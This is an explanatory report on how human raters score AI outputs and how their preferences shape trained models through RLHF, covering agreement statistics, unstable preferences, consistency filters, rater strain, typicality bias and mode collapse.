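# Human ratings of AI outputs, and how to read a model's departure from what raters expect

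## What do raters do, and how are their scores used?

Raters, also called annotators or labellers, are people who score or compare the answers that AI models produce. Developers use the scores to train models towards the kind of answer that people scored highly, and to rank finished models against one another. Raters' judgment matters because many requests to a chatbot, such as for advice or a draft letter, have no answer that a computer could check.

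*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper from Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, describes a study in which 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and wanted to know when to work on it. Answer A proposed two work blocks, an evening rehearsal and some spare time the next morning. It left the exact hours open and asked what time it was. Answer B drew on stored notes about the participant, including one that they worked best around noon. It scheduled the slides from 12:00 to 2:00, and polishing and a timed run-through from 4:30 to 5:30. The participant chose "A much better" and left no explanation.

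Many people would have guessed the opposite, because Answer B was more specific and relied on a profile that the participant had been given the chance to correct.

### Rating formats and guidelines

That participant gave a pairwise preference, which means choosing the better of two outputs to the same prompt. The form offered five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and the instruction was to judge "purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user".

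Raters can also rank more than two outputs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. Each ranking shows which output the labeller preferred in every pair, so ranking four outputs gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

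Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether both were bad, so developers use numerical scales for that. InstructGPT's labellers also rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. A weakness of scales is that one person's 5 may be another person's 6.

A rubric breaks the judgment into written criteria, such as accuracy or relevance, which the rater scores one by one. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial in which annotators first picked which of the long research reports they preferred overall, on randomly assigned questions. Later they compared reports criterion by criterion, and in the last round each of five annotators wrote five questions on a topic they knew very well. In open public voting, by contrast, anyone can visit a website, type a question and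 vote for one of two anonymous answers by whatever standard they like.

Paid raters usually work from written guidelines. OpenAI asked its labellers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted in the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness normally came first. A much more helpful output could still be rated higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labellers to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task, which they could only answer using their own idea of a good assistant.

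In another task, labellers judged offensive language against their own expectations. They read the start of a sentence and a model's continuation, and gave the top score for relative toxicity when the continuation was "more toxic than you'd expect given the input". Two people who expect different levels of rudeness after the same opening words will score the same continuation differently, even if both follow the instructions.

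Guidelines also change within a project. OpenAI had labellers put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore rank an answer that helped a user with something risky high in one phase and low in the other. The labellers also had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this inference could differ from what the user meant.

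### From choices to a trained model

Ratings shape a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT is the standard example, and its training had three steps.

1. Labellers wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
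3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 for which no person had rated anything. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

In the third step, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, so any patterns it learned from their choices, sound or not, also affect the scores of answers the raters never saw.

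Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half that raters prefer A, and this probability, P, approaches one as A's reward rises further above B's. Solving for the gap gives rA - rB = ln(P/(1 - P)). If raters prefer A 70% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.20. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding ten points to every reward would not change the predictions.

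The reward model learns its rewards from raters' choices. For each pair of answers, its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. Suppose it scores answer A 0.85 higher than answer B, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7 that a rater picks A. The loss is then -ln(0.7), about 0.36, when a rater picks A, and -ln(0.3), about 1.20, when a rater picks B. If 70 raters in 100 pick A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, so training moves the reward model toward that gap.

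The same 0.85 can describe different groups of people. All 100 raters might lean mildly towards A, each picking it seven times in ten, or 70 might be certain of A and 30 certain of B. The formula gives the same number in both cases, and the language model trains on that number.

In the last step, a language model trained only to maximize reward tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the model from step one). If an answer has become twice as likely, the penalty is 0.69β. The developer sets β to control how far the new model can drift from the model from step one.

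The method worked very well by the raters' own standard. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim that it captured human values in general.

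### Measuring agreement

A group's preferences are easier to interpret when its members agree. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when chance agreement is higher. If each rater picks the longer answer 80% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they will agree by chance on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 70% agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.06.

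Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and works with missing scores and different kinds of scale. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation comes from differences between the items rather than between the raters.

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Assuming chance agreement of 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The second group agreed more often without taking the screening test that OpenAI used to choose the training labellers. That test selected partly for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, which might be expected to inflate the training labellers' agreement with one another.

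Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), several AI models acted as raters and agreed on 78% of comparisons on average, but their Fleiss's kappa was only 0.39. Agreement also depends on what raters have to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 emotional-support replies from chatbots. Their kappa was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user had said.

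Even a kappa of 1 would not make the raters right. People who share a false belief agree perfectly about it.

### Rating practice in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT needed about 40 contractors. The work has since become an industry, and professionals now do much of it. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026 it was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* put average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour and Mercor's advertised rate for doctors at $110 to $250. Recruiters have since offered attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*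 (2026).

Raters' tasks have changed along with the people doing them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), followed a former freelance journalist, whom it calls Katya, into a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours. According to the article, the shift came about because chatbots trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to see whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies paid professionals to write rubrics that could serve as tests.

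Raters still do simple grading too. Katya's next project was to assess conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. One criterion was whether the tone was suitable. Raters can also be rushed. A contractor told bianet for *Humans in the machine* that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that work running over the limit went unpaid.

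Developers also use other AI models as raters, which are cheaper and faster, and check them against people, with varying results. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, and AI raters agreed with one another on more than 90%. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers dementia-care dialogues in which an AI model plays the caregiver. The preference derived from an AI rater's scores matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs of caregiver responses, a kappa of 0.64.

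The AI rater did much worse in the study of personal questions. Even when it could see the question, the stored notes and both answers, it picked the user's own choice only 58.1% of the time. Always picking the answer written without notes would have scored 55.0%. The AI rater favoured the personalised answer in about two thirds of cases, while users did so in fewer than half. This is probably partly because users were judging answers to their own questions, about their own lives, and knew things that no outside judge could. Giving the AI rater explicit criteria raised its score only to 59.6%. A statistical model that learned from other users' choices how much weight to give each criterion reached 72.8%.

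Public arenas don't select their raters. The French government opened one, compar:IA, in October 2024, partly because English dominates the existing preference data. A visitor types any question, reads two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and may react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only afterward. Visitors don't need an account and aren't paid. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French, and 250,000 votes. The government publishes the data for research and training, and ranks the models weekly with the Bradley-Terry formula.

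The site's openness has drawbacks. The site records no ages, professions or education levels, so its operators cannot tell whose preferences the ranking reflects. Termignon and colleagues add that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and that length and a confident tone may sway them.

In the first ranking, published in November 2025, Mistral Medium 3.1, a mid-sized French model, came first. Two lightweight Google models followed, and OpenAI's best entry was seventh. LeBigData, in *La France dévoile son classement des IA... et c'est du gros bullshit*, found this implausible, since other models led the international benchmarks. aivancity's *Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty* makes the milder point that the ranking measures preference, not performance. The votes could mean that voters missed errors a benchmark would have caught, or that they valued something benchmarks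 leave out, such as natural French.

A single score presents the same difficulty. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so two people may give opposite scores without disagreeing about anything in the text. The participant with the presentation may have asked at three in the afternoon, when a plan starting at noon was useless, in which case the output was at fault. They may have disliked an assistant that brought up their habits, in which case perhaps neither the output nor the rater was at fault. Or they may have skimmed answer B and missed that it suited them, in which case the rater was at fault. The data would record "A much better" in all three cases, and a reward model would learn the same thing from each. When an output departs from what a rater expects, deciding which of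 the two was wrong, if either, therefore requires information other than the score.

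## Do ratings express settled preferences?

A participant who marked "A much better" might have chosen answer B a week later. Training on ratings assumes that this is rare, because each rater has a preference between the outputs and the form captures it. Researchers have mostly debated how to combine conflicting preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first question is whether a rating expresses a preference at all, because some do not, and no method of combining ratings can recover opinions that the raters never held.

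### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings by how much they reveal about what the rater values. Most of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people of varied backgrounds scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, sometimes scoring the same answer more than once.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave scores of 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby.

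In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have no view to report. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later survey researchers found that results change sharply when the form includes "I don't know". Rating forms often lack that option, and "about the same" is no substitute because it is a judgment about the two outputs.

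A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. When a chatbot was asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, it declined to take a side, and one rater scored the reply 87 and later 54. The reply was both balanced and evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build preferences when asked for them instead of looking them up in memory. Part of the evidence is that some people choose A over B when asked to pick, yet give B the higher number when asked to rate each one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown in 1981 that wording also affects choices. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are identical.

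Constructed preferences still carry some information. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of settings, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that as a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. Problems arise when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first on the page.

A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the rating process. In one PRISM case, the chatbot repeated the user's question word for word. The same rater gave this reply a 47 once and a 1 another time, which suggests that they had not read it when they gave the 47.

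A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, although it may not be fully formed. It tends to last, stay the same when the question is reworded and predict what the person chooses. In one case, a user wrote that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the chatbot agreed. The rater scored that agreement 63 and 85. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these moderate scores as signs of a real but unsettled view on whether a chatbot should endorse political statements.

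People may also fail to notice when someone switches the answer they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants compare pairs of chatbot answers. On four trials each, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They raised no objection in 91% of the 200 trials. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's link with the morning star to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

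This doesn't prove that the participants would have chosen differently if asked again. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some may have trusted the website over their own memory. 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications described the answer the person had originally picked. The result casts more doubt on written explanations as a quality check. When participants did not challenge a swap, their justifications were as long as those for answers they had actually chosen and took as much time to write, so a fluent reason is weak evidence of a settled preference.

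### Tests of consistency

A single score cannot show which kind of response produced it. The remedy that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to ask the same rater again while changing something that should not matter. The simplest measure is

consistency = repeated items given the same answer / all repeated items

If raters chose between two outputs by guessing, their consistency would be about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, few people give the same score twice, so two scores can count as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other.

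| What changes | Procedure | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The rater scores the same item again in a later session | A non-attitude, or an unstable constructed preference |
| Wording | The rater scores the same request in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | The rater compares the same two answers with their positions reversed | A habit of favouring one position, or of settling for a quick answer |
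| Item | The rater scores several items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or a real one that is still forming |

The wording test is easy to get wrong because similar wordings can ask for different things. "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" ask for much the same thing. But a careful rater may well answer "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" differently, because the second also asks about completeness.

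Repeating items is cheap. If five raters each score 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 bill. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items in between so that raters don't just remember their earlier score. A full programme, with new sessions a week or two later and interviews about how raters understood the questions, roughly doubles the cost.

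Even a perfect consistency score can mislead, because raters may consistently interpret the same word in different ways. Suppose a user writes that their father has just died, and the chatbot replies with an accurate list of legal formalities. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives the reply 85 for helpfulness, and gives it 85 again a month later. Another rater, who reads "helpful" as "comforting", gives it 30 both times. Both raters have a consistency of 1. Changing "helpful" to "assists the user effectively" may not lower either rater's consistency, because each can interpret the new phrase the same way they interpreted "helpful".

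This is measurement non-invariance, where the same question measures different things in different people. Both raters have genuine preferences, but their average score of 57.5 describes neither the information nor the comfort in the reply. Researchers can detect the problem by asking raters what they took the word to mean. They can also test for differential item functioning, where people score an item differently even though their other answers suggest the same underlying attitude. Asking about information and comfort separately might remove the disagreement.

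### Repeated scores and reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. After reading each case, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

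The 25 cases make up 57% of the inconsistent pairs, but that figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were labeled non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat that pattern as support for their categories, but it largely follows from their judgment that such exchanges give people nothing to have a preference about. A rater might have had a reason for scoring the same greeting differently, such as comparing it with other answers they had just read. The 44 cases do establish that some people give very different scores to the same text.

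The other dataset, *PluriHarms*, has no repeated items. To build it, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 prompts for harmfulness, assuming that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100. Participants were asked to place everything else in between according to their own values.

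To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

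The pairs may not all have been equivalent. On average, raters scored the first reactor prompt at 79.6 and the second at 64.7, so many may have seen a difference between rapidly raising reactivity and maximizing power output. In another pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but one added "without exploiting them" and the other asked for detailed steps. Under the researchers' own rule, a prompt with added information counts as a different item. The third pair consisted of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

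Differences in meaning can't explain every odd score, though. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, and 7.9% of responses ranked them in the opposite order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version with injuries. Those scores are hard to explain by any moral view, although the rater may have misread the scale.

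### Does the filter remove careful raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues say in their summary that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Since no one in PluriHarms scored anything twice, "inconsistent" needed another definition. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

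inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on one theme more alike than randomly chosen prompts. Most raters' average ratio was below 1. The researchers split the raters at the median, so the filter drops about half of them, which is far more than a few careless raters.

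The detailed results show a smaller effect than the summary does. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published 18.6% matches only the sum of the two, 28 prompts, but no single filter would change that many. Dropping a random half of the raters would probably also change some verdicts near the cut-off.

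The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Across all raters, the inconsistency ratio had a correlation of -0.65 with the mean score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments make ratings more permissive.

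That conclusion assumes that widely spread scores are a sign of instability, but a careful rater can produce them too. For example, five prompts on one theme might range from innocent to dangerous. A rater who weighs each prompt separately might score them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, a variance of 1,060. Another, who objects to the whole topic, might give 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, a variance of 26. If random sets of each person's scores have a variance of 1,060, the careful rater's ratio is 1 and the other's is about 0.02. A rater who answered at random would also average about 1, so the filter could discard both that rater and the careful one.

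This is more likely in PluriHarms than in most datasets. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, keeping the topic fixed while raising the harm step by step. The final set contains at most two versions of any one prompt, but it deliberately mixes levels of harm, and average human scores rose with the intended level (a correlation of 0.59). An attentive rater's scores should therefore spread out within a theme.

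The link with strictness may have the same cause, and both strict and relaxed raters could have stable preferences. People who condemn entire topics get low ratios and high average scores, while people who are relaxed about most requests and give high scores only to the worst get higher ratios and low averages.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters' age, education, politics or psychological traits predicted their ratios, and found almost no connection. This is some evidence that the filter doesn't single out one social group, but weaker evidence that it doesn't single out particular opinions. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, but traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A filter could therefore remove an unusual view without changing the panel's demographics much.

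So the filter could remove careful raters with unusual views, and the published analysis cannot show how often it does. Having the same people rate the same prompts again would answer much of this question. If raters with high ratios gave similar scores the second time, the spread in their scores would reflect differences they see between prompts. If their scores changed widely, the case for discounting them would be much stronger. Separating error from real differences between raters takes other statistical methods. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unknown whether the filter improves a trained model.

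### Where preferences are probably stable

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many rating tasks probably draw on stable preferences, particularly when one output is clearly better. Comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract survey question. They are mainly concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters on which people's values differ.

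InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is compatible with some of the labellers' choices being random. Suppose a share q of the choices were coin flips and all the others favoured InstructGPT. Then 1 - q + q/2 = 0.85, so q = 0.30. This assumption gives the largest possible share of coin flips, so at least 70% of the choices reflected something other than chance, though not necessarily quality.

Reliable ratings of easy pairs may not make up for unreliable ratings of close ones. Wu deliberately swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs, then trained reward models on the data. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps left most of the learned signal intact, while swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu argues that people's choices are least settled on these close pairs. That is plausible, but the supporting measurements come from AI raters,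 which were more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when their first preference had been weak.

### Stress and working conditions

The work itself may also change a rater's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that long exposure to distressing material, heavy workloads and poor support could alter what raters reward. They predict that people under strain will come to favour chatbot answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, and to like practical advice less.

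If many raters work under the same conditions, their ratings could shift in the same direction, and collecting more ratings would not cancel the shift. Suppose raters normally choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, and strain affects 20% of ratings, making that choice 15 percentage points more likely. The overall share choosing it would rise by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, to 53%. The reward model would then learn a gap of ln(0.53/0.47), about 0.12, between two answers it would otherwise have scored equally. If InstructGPT-style training used a penalty β of 0.1, an ideally trained model's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other would rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

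Those figures only illustrate the mechanism. The paper sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but reports no data. In the proposed pilot, versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, from three stages of training would answer 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. Researchers would measure how early and how strongly each answer validates the user's feelings, and how soon it moves on to advice.

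The pilot would test whether these measurements work, but it could not show that strained raters caused any difference it found. GPT-4o, another AI model, rated the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu's training. A direct test would need AI companies' records to see whether individual raters favor validating answers more as they are exposed to more distressing content. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

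Ordinary repeat tests could miss the effect, because a rater who is exhausted in both sessions may give the same score twice. The sessions would have to take place under different conditions, such as before and after a week of reading conversations about self-harm.

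## What do raters reward besides quality?

A rater can score consistently and still reward something other than quality. An answer may score well because it sounds familiar, looks well organized or agrees with the person who asked. Familiarity matters most for unexpected outputs, because raters who prefer what they already know will mark down an unusual answer even when it is just as good.

### Familiar text

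Raters tend to score familiar, predictable text higher than equally good but unusual text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. Older psychology research gave them reason to expect it, because people tend to like things more when they have seen them before and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

To measure familiarity, the researchers used base models, which are language models that have learned to predict text but have had no training on ratings. A base model gives a high probability to text that resembles what people commonly write. The researchers assumed that raters' scores follow this formula:

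reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

The number α (alpha) is the strength of the bias toward familiar answers. If it is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

The main test used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, Zhang and colleagues found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had roughly a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. When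 they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers found that in four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. Chance would give 50%. This evidence is weaker because they could not match these answers for correctness, and because GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets.

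### From a small bias to repeated answers

Training can amplify a bias like this. With a drift penalty of strength β, like InstructGPT's, an ideally trained model follows a simple rule for any two answers A and B:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((reward of A - reward of B)/β)

Suppose the answers are equally good and had probabilities pA and pB under the base model, which is also where training starts. Their rewards then differ only by α × ln(pA/pB). Putting that into the rule gives

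new odds = (pA/pB) × (pA/pB)^(α/β) = (pA/pB)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Without typicality bias, γ (gamma) is 1, and equally good answers keep their old proportions. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which favours whichever answer was already more common.

In a made-up example, three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so γ = 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If γ were 5, the first joke would come up about 92% of the time. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a chatbot repeatedly asked for a joke about coffee kept returning the one about a coffee that filed a police report because it "got mugged".

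The 0.57 from HelpSteer can't go directly into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the HelpSteer estimate used the average per token (a word or part of a word). For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With a β of 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 we would get from using 0.57 directly. The bias could still have a large effect, because the probabilities of long answers differ enormously. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival gains about 0.35 in reward, which at the same β would multiply its odds by about 33.

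Human ratings are probably not the only cause of mode collapse, and in some models they may not be the main one. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model, after each stage of training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss came before the preference training. The rest is also hard to attribute to human raters, since GPT-4o rated many of Tulu's comparisons.

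Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a similar pattern in Olmo 3, another open family of models. The version trained to reason step by step learned from example answers written by just two other AI models. It lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during imitation training, and only another 4% during preference training. A version with more varied examples lost 38% during imitation training and then 23% during preference training. They conclude that the choice of training data largely determines the stage at which variety disappears.

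Some of that loss of variety is welcome, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones. On a set of programming problems, only 38% of the lost variety came from giving a narrower range of correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way for users to get the variety back, called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a spread of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. With Tulu after preference training, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while direct requests kept about a quarter.

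Much of verbalized sampling's gain in diversity may come from asking for several answers. People rated how different two jokes were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Direct requests averaged 1.83, requests for five jokes 2.93, and requests for five jokes with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. In tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, or slightly worse. The method's success is good evidence that trained models can still produce unusual answers, but the method would work whether raters or imitation training had made those answers rare.

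### Is predictable text also clearer?

The answers in each HelpSteer pair matched only in correctness, so they could still differ in clarity, organization or completeness. Muddled sentences are hard for people to follow and for models to predict, so part of α could be a sound preference for clear writing.

Predictability and quality overlap. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping found that more probable answers were often more correct, although this depended on the task, the model and how the answer was chosen. Methods that search for the most probable answer often found one that was more probable but less correct. Earlier research cited by Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that the quality of generated text falls when the text is either very improbable or very probable.

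Experts may also like the style that models produce. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 polish passages from research papers, then asked 20 specialists in the field to rate the original and polished passages. The specialists found the polished versions clearer and more exciting overall, even though several of their comments about AI writing were negative. The polished versions had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary.

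These ratings are consistent with the idea that a standard style has real merit, but they don't prove it, since a text may feel clear simply because its style is familiar. A better test would be to ask readers questions about the content. Raters would have had a good reason to prefer the more predictable version if readers understood it better, but the preference would look more like a bias if readers understood both versions equally well.

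AI raters seem to favour familiar text as well. They tend to prefer answers from their own family of models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that they find these answers more predictable, with each token about twice as probable. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family preference by 61%. The preference for predictable text may not come from training. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two model families through training and found that the models wrote increasingly predictable stories, but barely changed how much they favoured predictable stories as raters.

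### Favoured words

Chatbots are often recognizable by the words they overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether raters' preferences could be responsible.

The researchers first looked for words that training on preferences might have made more common. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before that training and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's output and 51.4 times in the second's. The second version had also been through other kinds of training, so this comparison alone could not show that preferences caused the increase.

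Juzek and Ward then had the trained model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts. For 30 of these, they paired a version containing many of the suspect words with one of similar length containing few. They left out the most notorious words, including "delve", because readers might already dislike them.

AI companies often hire raters in the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from such countries where English is widely used. About 90% were from Africa. In the 4,039 ratings they kept, participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

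The evidence for this is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the very strong result they report from it compares 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce.

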